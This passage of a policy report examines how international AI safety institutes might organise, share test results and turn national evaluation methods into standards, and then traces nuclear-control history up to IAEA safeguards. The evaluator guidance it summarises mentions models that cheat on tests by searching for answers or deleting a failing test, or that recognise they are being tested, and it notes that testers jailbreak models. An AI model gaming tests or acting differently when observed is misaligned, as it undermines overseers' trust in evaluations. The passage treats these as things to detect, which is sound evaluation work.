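Shortly before the Network's first meeting, CSIS and IAPS each published ideas for its structure. Neither wanted one institute to do the testing for all the others.

The IAPS design had three tiers of membership. Core members, which had established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and have access to all shared resources. Associate members, which were just beginning work on AI safety, would join working groups but not vote. Observers, which might include companies, universities and other governments, would take part in particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent British and American representatives and one to three seats rotating among the other core members. Permanent working groups would follow subjects such as safety incidents, and temporary ones would each build a particular test. Joint funding would support the secretariat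 and help poorer members take part, and contributions might eventually be based on GDP.

CSIS was less specific about institutions. It suggested meeting about every six months, setting a minimum level of expertise for new members, and giving more responsibility to the mature institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore. It hoped that the United States would lead and would earn that position by committing enough money and time. CSIS also predicted that companies could use good test results to attract customers, but Microsoft helped fund its paper.

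The two think tanks' caution about a hub is clearest in IAPS's advice on companies. IAPS would have admitted companies only as observers and excluded them from discussions such as setting the Network's priorities. It also advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, although this would have let more institutes test them and spared companies from repeating some procedures. Technical details might help a rival copy a model, and some members had weaker computer security than others. Companies would probably prefer to choose their partners, especially as the EU AI Office can regulate them. The British and American institutes might not want to share their special relationships with companies either.

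IAPS identified a similar problem with sharing test results. A company may be less willing to agree to voluntary testing if it knows other governments will see the results. This is a serious difficulty for a hub, because developers may show it less as it reports more fully to its members.

The table compares the proposals with what the UK government, UK AISI and NIST had announced by July 2026.

| Subject | Proposal in 2024 | Position by July 2026 |
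|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | IAPS: small, with permanent British and American places and others that rotate | Britain as coordinator; no separate secretariat announced |
| Leadership | CSIS: earned by contribution, ideally American | American chair, then British coordinator from December 2025 |
| Working groups | IAPS: some permanent, some temporary | Different members led different tests and wrote separate papers; no permanent groups announced |
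| Funding | IAPS: a joint mechanism | Separate pledges for research; no common fund announced |
| Companies | IAPS: observers only | Present at meetings in San Diego and Seoul, but not members |
| Membership | IAPS: three tiers; CSIS: a minimum level of expertise | The same ten members; no tiers announced |
| Meetings | CSIS: about every six months | Gaps of five to eight months between the main meetings |

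The members have either adopted the parts of CSIS's proposal that needed neither a budget nor formal rules, or arrived at them independently. The choice of Britain as coordinator fits CSIS's principle that the member with the best-funded institute should have the role, although CSIS had hoped that member would be the United States.

### Regional groups instead of a centre

In July 2026, after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the Atlantic Council published a case for a federated model. Regional networks would develop expertise in their own languages and conditions and contribute it to shared baselines. The Smart Africa AI Council was one suggested starting point. The regions would need a common way to report incidents, compatible tests and tools, and a regular survey of each country's capabilities. The Atlantic Council's main complaint about the present arrangement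 is that a handful of countries develop, test and govern models that people use everywhere. It wants knowledge to flow in both directions instead of outward from a single centre.

A federation could include many more countries than the Network does. A full mesh of 50 countries would need 1,225 links (50 × 49 ÷ 2). Five regional groups of ten, each with a coordinator, would need nine links inside each group and ten between the coordinators, or 55 in all. Losing one coordinator would cut off nine countries and leave the other 40 in contact. Because this is a mesh of small hubs, the countries in each region would have to worry about their own dominant member.

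Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) had already made a broader case for a "network of networks" in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They accept that some efforts will duplicate others, and expect these efforts to serve as experiments, some of which will fail without bringing down the rest. Like the Atlantic Council, they compare such a network to the internet, which has no central governing body.

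Farrell and Newman chose the internet as a case partly because people often describe it as decentralised, and they still found hubs from which the United States could extract information. A federation with no official centre might likewise develop an unofficial one wherever the models, computers and money are.

The federated proposal would be hardest to apply to early access to models, which the Atlantic Council did not discuss. Five regional groups would need 25 arrangements with five developers, half as many as the Network's ten members would need separately. But a developer that would refuse access to a national institute has no obvious reason to grant it to a regional group, unless the region has a law to enforce or a large market to bargain with. The EU has both, while an African group would have much less to bargain with, so the regions that most need a say would find it hardest to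 get access.

A federation could still improve the tests that others run. A regional group could write its own questions and send them to an institute that already had access to the model, much as Kenya wrote fraud tasks that Singapore ran. The developer would not have to give another group of testers access, and the region's languages would get some attention. But the region would have to trust the institute's results, and the institute would again be a hub.

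*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a different route to confidential evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, would rely on a federation of secure reviewers, including national institutes, independent evaluators and university laboratories. The conference would assign the work and check that the reviewers were adequate, while each reviewer kept its own secure facilities. The Network could likewise separate the body that assigns a test from the body that keeps the confidential evidence. However, this approach would do little to secure early access from a company that did not care about publishing at the conference.

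### Which structure suits which job

A mesh with a modest coordinator suits the sharing of methods, because most methods are easy to copy and they improve when several institutes try them independently. Agreeing on standards also needs wide participation, but someone has to manage the drafts and set the timetable, so a small secretariat would be more useful than a testing hub.

The institutes need more than one way to share test results. Ordinary results can go to every member. Findings about weapons or unfixed weaknesses are better held by one or two secure centres, which can send the other members a summary and advice on what to do. Adan and colleagues would go further and share even the methods for national security tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

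Members should send incident warnings through a centre and directly to each other at the same time. A warning is short, so sending it twice takes almost no extra effort, and a delay could do great harm. Neither route helps if nobody reports the incident, and Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

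A hub saves the most work on early access, where it replaces 50 arrangements with five. Two centres would be safer than one, provided that the second had its own leverage over developers and did not depend on the goodwill of the first centre's government. The EU AI Office has the legal basis for that leverage, though UK AISI has a stronger testing record.

Checking whether companies keep their commitments depends least on structure. A hub, a mesh and a federation could all supply people able to read a developer's internal records, but none would give them the right to demand those records.

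## How does a national test become a shared standard?

Much has to happen before one country's finding changes what a developer does in another, however the institutes organise themselves. Suppose CAISI gives an unreleased American model 100 tasks that involve breaking into computer systems, and the model completes 83. That score cannot become a standard, because it describes one model and goes out of date when the developer releases the next. The method, which includes the choice of tasks, the instructions to the model and the rules for scoring, can last longer.

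Five things have to happen before developers in other countries must test their models the same way. An institute tests a model, decides what it may share with institutes in other countries, and agrees with them on a testing method. A standards body then adopts the method, and a law, a contract or the market gives companies a reason to follow it. Different people decide at each step, and the process can stop at any step.

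### The test

The developer first decides whether to share an unreleased model, since CAISI cannot demand one. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators could measure capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. NIST (2026) told an advisory committee in March that some of CAISI's agreements also waive a company's terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak the model.

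The institute's own government also influences what it tests. The May agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the White House's AI Action Plan and directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A test may therefore never happen if the company refuses access or the government wants its institute to test something else.

### What the other institutes may know

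CAISI now has a result that the other nine members of the Network would like to see. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide how much to tell them. It focuses on the British and American institutes because they are closest to the developers and so have the most to share.

She argues that sharing would avoid duplicated work, discourage forum shopping, spare companies conflicting demands, and reassure governments without leading developers of their own.

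The dangers are leaks and the loss of companies' cooperation. A leak could help a rival country's developers catch up or help a criminal misuse a model. Test methods are also a risk, because attackers can use the same techniques as evaluators to draw dangerous abilities out of a model.

Thurnherr proposes that an institute with a reason to share information first ask whether the information might be proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Thurnherr uses the answers to sort information into three categories. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information.

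| Category and recommendation | What it contains | Benefits of sharing | Dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | More capable institutes and more agreement between them | Low |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Early research; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed test methods; test results for released models | A common picture of what current models can do; more institutes able to test | Attackers could use leaked methods; developers may resent detailed results |
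| "High trust": keep from the Network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; trade secrets; reports of cyberattacks on developers | More trust between institutes; time to prepare for misuse | Competitors and hostile states could gain secrets; developers may withdraw access |

In the hypothetical case, CAISI could share its software and general approach with the Network immediately. It would withhold the score until the developer released the model, then decide how much detail to give. It might withhold the prompts that produced the score for longer.

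This is a sensible way to protect an institute's access, but the other members would learn of a dangerous ability only once the model was on sale. Thurnherr is cautious because the institutes cannot compel companies to hand over information. As she points out, a company's goodwill would matter less if they could, so the institutes would have to revise the categories often. She also calls for finer categories. "Evaluation results" currently covers both a single overall score and a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack, and an institute could share the score much more safely.

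She mentions two further dangers that her categories leave out. Institutes that share everything may all end up with the same methods and blind spots, and a strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

The Canadian institute instead bases what evaluators share on who receives it. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published for the Network's series on open questions, distinguishes between the public, the developer and trusted bodies. The public would get the purpose, method and limits of a test. The developer might need the details of every weakness to fix them. Trusted bodies, among which the paper counts the Network's members, could receive even jailbreak methods through a secure channel.

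That is more generous than Thurnherr's proposal, under which detailed methods would be shared case by case. The Canadians weigh the danger of misuse, but they do not discuss what an institute should do if it has promised a developer confidentiality. They also want evaluators to keep a large part of their test questions secret, because developers may train later models on any public questions, and a high score would then mean little. But secrecy also makes it harder for others to check an institute's result, so the Canadians propose that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, should look after the secret questions.

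CAISI already has a special arrangement with UK AISI. NIST listed UK AISI among its partners under memoranda of understanding, the kind of agreement that provides for confidential sharing of test results. The other partners were three frontier developers and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. No other member of the Network was on the list. An institute can therefore share a result with one ally and no others, either because it thinks wider sharing is unwise or because its agreement with the developer forbids it.

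### Agreeing on a method

Institutes can agree on how to test without sharing confidential results. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science did so in July 2026 in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), their guidance for independent evaluators who run existing tests. The guidance draws most notably on NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guide to the same kind of testing.

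The members want evaluators to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure. "Hacking ability" would be too vague for the imaginary test, because a model that finds flaws in a piece of code may still be unable to break into a defended network. The evaluator then looks for existing tests of the chosen ability and reads some of the questions. The test should not be so easy that every leading model does well, or so hard that they all fail, and the model should not have seen the answers in training. Comparing the model's score with a human score on the same questions helps show whether 10% is poor or impressive.

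Evaluators should score every model by the same rules, but they can give different models different instructions. To compare how models respond to a particular prompt, they have to keep it fixed, but to find out the best each model can do, they should look for the prompt that works best for that model. This distinction partly settles the problem behind the three different reading-comprehension scores in the Network's pilot.

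An evaluator who searches for the best prompt by repeatedly adjusting it on the same questions may end up with one that works only on those questions. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. They recommend dividing the questions into groups: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the prompt and settings, and 20–30% that the evaluator leaves untouched until the final run.

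Following that advice makes results less precise when questions are scarce. In an example from ISED, a score of 83% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, a range that allows for luck in which questions the evaluator chose. Suppose CAISI kept 25 of its 100 tasks for the final run and the model completed 21. The score would be 84%, almost the same, but the interval would widen to about 65% to 94%. The members accept that their percentages are a rule of thumb and that an evaluator with a very large set can use a smaller share for adjustments. This helps evaluators with thousands of multiple-choice questions, but not those with 100 difficult hacking tasks.

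Much of the remaining advice is about keeping records and being suspicious of the results:

- Run each question several times, because a model's answers vary even at a temperature of zero.
- If another AI model does the marking, compare a sample of its marks with human ones.
- Keep full logs of both the tested model and the marker, along with the model version, the company that hosted it and every setting.
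- Check whether the model cheated, for example by searching for the answers online or deleting a test that it was failing.
- Report any sign that the model recognised the test as a test. The absence of such a sign does not prove that it failed to notice.
- Compare early results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that the host is running a degraded version of the model.

An evaluator who does all this will produce a score that others can understand and perhaps repeat. The members did not try to explain how to interpret it. Their guidance can help institutes in London and Tokyo measure the same thing when both report 83%, but the institutes can't use it to decide whether a model that scores 83% is too dangerous to release. The members also left open which steps an evaluator with little money may skip.

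Software may spread a common method faster than guidance does. UK AISI's Inspect puts a test's questions to the model, handles errors, records the results and comes with many public tests. The members recommend it alongside Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. Anyone can add a test to Inspect's library, subject to rules in UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. For instance, contributors should write as little custom code as possible, and pass-or-fail tests should report accuracy with its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An evaluator in Nairobi who runs such a test will report uncertainty in the same form as one in London, without anyone having negotiated an agreement.

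Shared software would also have prevented part of the gap between the pilot's maths scores. But a fault in Inspect could affect everyone who relies on it. UK AISI makes the final decisions about the official version, although anyone who disagrees can copy the code and change it.

The ten members decide by consensus what goes into the Network's guidance, so the process can also stop at this stage. Even if they all accept a method, Japan is not obliged to rely on an American result obtained with it. That obligation would require mutual recognition, which national measurement laboratories have for one another's certificates.

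### From guidance to a formal standard

The most widely recognised route to a formal standard runs through two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on AI is called SC 42. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024), each country sends one delegation, usually from its national standards body, and every delegation has an equal vote. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members. It had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more.

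To make its method an ISO/IEC standard, an AI safety institute has to advise its national delegation or get one of its experts into a working group, and members have to approve a proposal for the work. Drafting is slow, and the committee normally revises a standard only every five years, though it may start sooner. Five years before the Network published its guidance, no AI safety institute existed and OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, an inconvenience for small evaluators, whereas institutes can publish their work for free.

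Fort compares three groups of countries that could write standards with help from the institutes. She rates each on speed, technical expertise and legitimacy, by which she means how widely countries and other interested parties would trust the outcome.

| Group | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Standards it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the Seoul statement | High | High | Low | Tests and safety thresholds for frontier models |
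| The United States and China, with or without the other Seoul signatories | Medium | High | Medium | Plans for responding to and recovering from incidents |
| All the members of SC 42 | Low | Low | High | Shared vocabulary; rules that let AI systems work together |

The Seoul group would be fast because it is small and its members mostly agree. Its institutes have technical staff and could use their own research in the draft standards. But most of the countries are rich American allies, so China and others might reject its standards. The older standards bodies might also resent the competition. Most institutes would need more staff and a wider mandate.

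Adding China would bring in the other country with leading developers, and agreement between the two largest AI powers would probably influence everyone else. Incident plans seem a good subject for talks because both sides could benefit without much trust. However, the talks would probably be private and exclude companies, civil society and poorer countries. American officials already suspect China of trying to manipulate international organisations, and China might not want to join a forum full of American allies. Fort therefore suggests that the two countries might have to meet alone.

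SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, already exists, and its members include Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, so its standards have the broadest support. Most delegations come from general standards bodies that know less about AI than the institutes do. They rely on experts from their own countries' industries, so companies have a good opportunity to shape the standards. Advice from an institute could balance that influence.

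Fort would use all three, with the institutes keeping the work consistent, and a small group could send its finished drafts to SC 42. The Network has begun to do something like the first part. It has the same members as the Seoul group, except that it includes Kenya and leaves out Germany and Italy. But the members have agreed on how to run certain tests, while Fort's main example for this group was common safety thresholds. Those require governments to agree on how much danger is acceptable, which technical expertise cannot settle.

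The European Commission asked Europe's own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards supporting the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and they have had to work to a legal timetable. Once they finish a standard, the Commission checks that it reflects the law and may list it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless there is evidence to the contrary. A private committee's text can therefore gain legal weight, but only if the Commission lists it.

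The work was behind schedule by April 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). In October, CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures they called exceptional (CEN-CENELEC, 2025, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts already involved would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026.

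This was a real case of Fort's choice between speed and legitimacy, and it was controversial. Critics complained that a smaller group and shorter procedures weakened consensus, according to the law firm CMS, and some of the drafters expected serious harm to the process. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. Concerns about legitimacy had already surfaced in January 2025, when a complainant to the European Ombudsman questioned the Commission about the bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee.

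The imaginary hacking test would not fit into this work. The standards the Commission requested cover high-risk AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Even a method that fits can fail at this stage because no delegation proposes it, the delegations cannot agree, or the text is finished too late to be useful.

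### Giving developers a reason

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of such models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, republished by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Companies must meet their duties under the AI Act, but signing the Code is only one way to show that they have.

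A signatory promises to use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, and to match the skills of the people who might misuse it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It must bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also notes that the company can do without outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already tested, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find them and failed.

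Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code has to submit a report on the model's risks, its safeguards and any external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In the imaginary case, a signatory would have to assess the danger of cyberattacks with good methods, rather than an easy test with a poor prompt, and write down what it found.

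A method from the institutes could become important without going through ISO. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the institutes develop a better test for hacking ability, a company that keeps using an inferior one will find it harder to defend its choice. The state of the art changes as the science advances, without the years that standards committees take to revise a text.

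The phrase is also vague, so someone has to decide which methods it covers. The Code could not refer to the Network's guidance, which came out a year later, and guidance for new evaluators may fall well short of the best current practice. The guidance does mention the Code's requirement that evaluations be reproducible and valid, both within the test and outside it. The process can still stop here if a company declines to sign the Code or uses one of its exceptions, or if the EU AI Office does not insist on compliance.

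CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may indicate which practices will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. This is plausible, because a company that has tested a model for the European market has little reason to discard the results when it sells the same model elsewhere. But the company might also offer a different version in Europe, or release the model there later.

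Contracts can also help turn a test into a shared standard without a new law. NIST hopes good evaluation practices will inform decisions about which AI products to buy. CAISI has partnered with the General Services Administration on ways to evaluate AI systems. If that agency made a NIST method a condition of sale, companies that wanted federal business would have to use it.

Ordinary customers are a less reliable source of pressure. A bank that buys a chatbot will want to know whether it leaks account details. The bank has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the chatbot could help someone attack a power station, because it would not bear most of the damage. Market demand is therefore likely to be stronger for tests of reliability than for tests of catastrophic risk.

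### The advantage of moving first

The first draft of a shared method usually comes from a country that already has the experts. NIST was still accepting public comments on its draft of AI 800-2 in March 2026. By July the Network had used this American draft as the starting point for an international text, adopting its three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

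The other members probably gained from this. They did not have to start from scratch, and they added their own material, including British advice on bringing out a model's abilities and references to a Singaporean guide to testing applications. The shared advice does not obviously favour American companies, since keeping logs and setting aside untouched questions helps anyone who wants an accurate result.

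A method can still favour its author's country by accident. In the Network's pilot, the American team used worked examples written only in English. If every institute had copied them, models might have looked worse in Yoruba or Swahili partly because of the test's setup.

The risk of deliberate favouritism is greater where a standard determines which products can work together. CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to make AI agents secure and able to work together. The initiative supports industry-led standards, American leadership in international standards bodies, openly developed protocols (rules by which programs communicate), and research on agents' security and identity. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, CAISI wants to build public trust in agents "while cementing U.S. dominance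 at the technological frontier".

Those aims may support each other for a while. Companies and users everywhere would benefit if an agent could prove whom it was acting for before it spent their money. But if the standard for such proof followed a system that one large American company already used, its competitors would have to rebuild their products while that company changed almost nothing. Fort recommended the broad membership of SC 42 for rules of this kind, because they work only if many countries adopt them. CAISI is starting with industry, and countries that join later may have to ask for amendments to a system already in use.

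NIST's AI Consortium raises the same question about who does the drafting. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it, invited new members and widened its purpose to include promoting the use of American AI. One of its six task groups writes "zero drafts", thorough early versions of standards, which NIST intends to submit to the private bodies that write the final ones. The programme still covers safety, as another group will exchange ideas on testing for chemical and biological dangers.

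Members of NIST's AI consortium include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits, and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Large developers know a lot about testing models, and a standard written without them might be impractical, but they also have an interest in tests that their own products can pass. Other companies, universities and charities can join if they have relevant expertise, and NIST has published outlines of the first two zero drafts for comment, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

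In its March presentation, NIST said one aim of its information technology laboratory was to "position the U.S. to dominate in the AI technical standards arena". CAISI's aims included shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. Another government that read these aims might reasonably examine the next American draft more carefully, even if the engineers who wrote it were thinking only about accurate measurement.

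The United States has one vote in ISO and IEC, like every other member, so it cannot impose a draft. But it can influence a standard by choosing the subject, defining the terms and arriving with a finished text while other delegations are still looking for experts. Smaller countries could limit that influence by testing a method on their own languages and locally made models before accepting it, as some have done in the joint exercises.

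Britain and the EU are also first movers, Britain with its testing software and the EU with its law. None of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute compared against the Code is based in the EU, so European officials may be tempted to demand expensive tests that would cost their own industry relatively little. American officials have the opposite incentive, because a demanding standard would burden American companies first.

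The next chance to shape a shared standard will probably concern AI agents. In March, NIST listed guidelines on agent security among its forthcoming publications, and the Network's members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. If NIST's guidelines come out first, the other nine members will have to decide how much of them to adopt.

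## What does the history of nuclear safety and inspection teach?

The best-known model for an international AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear plants around the world. People who cite it often confuse nuclear safety with nuclear safeguards. Safety means preventing accidents, and it is mainly a national duty. Each country licenses and supervises its own reactors, while foreign experts review and advise. Safeguards are international inspections to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state's own regulator cannot give other countries that assurance, because the state itself is the possible violator.

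AI safety institutes are closer to nuclear safety bodies than to safeguards inspectors. They are national bodies that work by consent and compare methods with colleagues abroad, and none of them checks whether another government is keeping a promise. Several test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but in doing so they examine a company's product, not a government's conduct. Unlike these institutes in Britain and the United States, a nuclear regulator can refuse a licence or shut down a reactor, and international reviewers assume that someone in the country has that power. Neither government has yet given its AI institute equivalent power.

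### Three hundred inspectors

American officials first considered an inspection agency but rejected it. In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how to control atomic energy. The committee passed the job to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. The group produced what historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

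*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explained that most of the steps in making fuel for power stations are much the same as those in making explosive for bombs. If governments owned the plants and only promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. One estimate was that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments.

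The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want to be inspectors. They expected scientists to find it dreary to audit other people's work for signs of bad faith, and their hosts to resent foreigners prying into industrial secrets. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the science and would struggle to find types of factory they did not know about. Any government that suspected a rival of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

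Their alternative was an international authority that would own and run the dangerous parts of the industry and leave the rest to nations and companies. Inspection would then be much simpler, because the mere existence of a dangerous plant owned or run by anyone else would be a violation. The authority would also do research, so its staff would know what to look for.

The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, the nearest alternative, needs some uranium to start one. Whoever controlled uranium would therefore control everything made from it. The consultants wrote that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

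The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have required the United States to give up its lead in atomic weapons. Acheson's committee estimated that sharing the facts other governments needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants conceded that their plan would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly, which they thought would end anyway.

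### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a longtime presidential adviser, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he said that no country should be able to escape these penalties by using its veto in the UN Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

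Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He wanted countries to ban atomic weapons first and consider enforcement afterwards, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed.

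Baruch's attack on the veto got most of the attention. Delegates privately called it "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the issue hardly mattered, because countries could have responded to a treaty violation as they saw fit, whatever the Security Council decided. The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Americans would have learned what the Soviet Union had before giving up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Washington was asking Moscow to show its only two cards, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, before deciding whether to go on with the game.

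Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have opened Soviet territory to foreigners, which Stalin considered a danger in itself. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet archive documents showing that he did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but under the Security Council. Many American officials were almost as reluctant to give up the bomb, since they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, though they warn against drawing too much from a single case.

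### The law that shut out Britain

While diplomats were still debating Baruch's plan, Congress made it much harder to share nuclear knowledge, even with allies. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made no exception for Britain, which had begun the first concerted bomb programme and then moved its experts into the American one as a junior partner. Section 10, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), barred exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret data about weapons or nuclear fuel with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

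The senators who voted for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had not seen a secret wartime agreement with Britain. According to the online article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the act's sponsor, Brien McMahon, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if the senators had seen the agreement. The article adds that the act led Britain to develop its own bomb. The act was probably not the only cause, because Zaidi and Dafoe trace the restart of the British programme to the American use of the bomb in August 1945, a year earlier.

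Cooperation returned in stages. Congress allowed some exchanges of restricted data in *Public Law 235* (1951), and the UK Parliament's *Atomic energy agreements* lists two agreements of June 1955, one on civil uses and one on information for defence. Congress changed the law again on 2 July 1958, the day before the two governments signed a much broader agreement. This agreement dealt mainly with classified information about nuclear weapons and came into force on 4 August, according to CVCE's *US–UK mutual defence agreement (Washington, 3 July 1958)*. An amendment the next year also let Britain buy components from the United States.

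The 1958 US-UK agreement has lasted. *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024), a text from IPFM, a group of experts on nuclear materials, includes amendments up to July 2024. GovInfo's *Policy of Commission* shows that American law still bars exchanges of restricted data except where Congress has made an exception.

Britain waited twelve years, until the 1958 agreement, to regain access to American nuclear technology, even though it was a close ally and had helped to build the bomb. This is a warning to any country that relies on goodwill for access to another's technology. Washington limited UK AISI's access to American models in 2026, and UK AISI has only a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, which is much weaker than the 1958 agreement.

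### From Atoms for Peace to inspections

By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so American secrecy had less to protect. That December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for uses such as electricity, farming and medicine. The IAEA, founded in 1957, never became the large fuel bank he had described, but it kept his basic bargain, in which countries accept inspection in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

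The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and those that had them promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

The IAEA is far weaker than the authority Baruch wanted, since it does not run the nuclear industry and cannot punish anyone. Its first safeguards rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but it now has 178 member states, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Signore Galilei's blog post on the Baruch Plan, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), suggests that partial measures may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The IAEA's history fits that conclusion, although the agency took decades to develop.

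Safeguards work rather like a financial audit:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it.
2. Plant operators measure what comes in, what goes out and what remains. The state sends these accounts to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors visit the plants, count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits, seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has opened a container or moved material.
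4. The agency reports the findings to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and the General Conference elects the other 22.
5. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

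Accounting for nuclear material is mostly subtraction. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg, but the inspectors find 104 kg. The missing kilogram could be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. To judge how much it matters, the inspectors compare it with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount that the IAEA says could be enough to make a bomb.

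| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional time limit for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if in spent fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month if fresh |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if fresh |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

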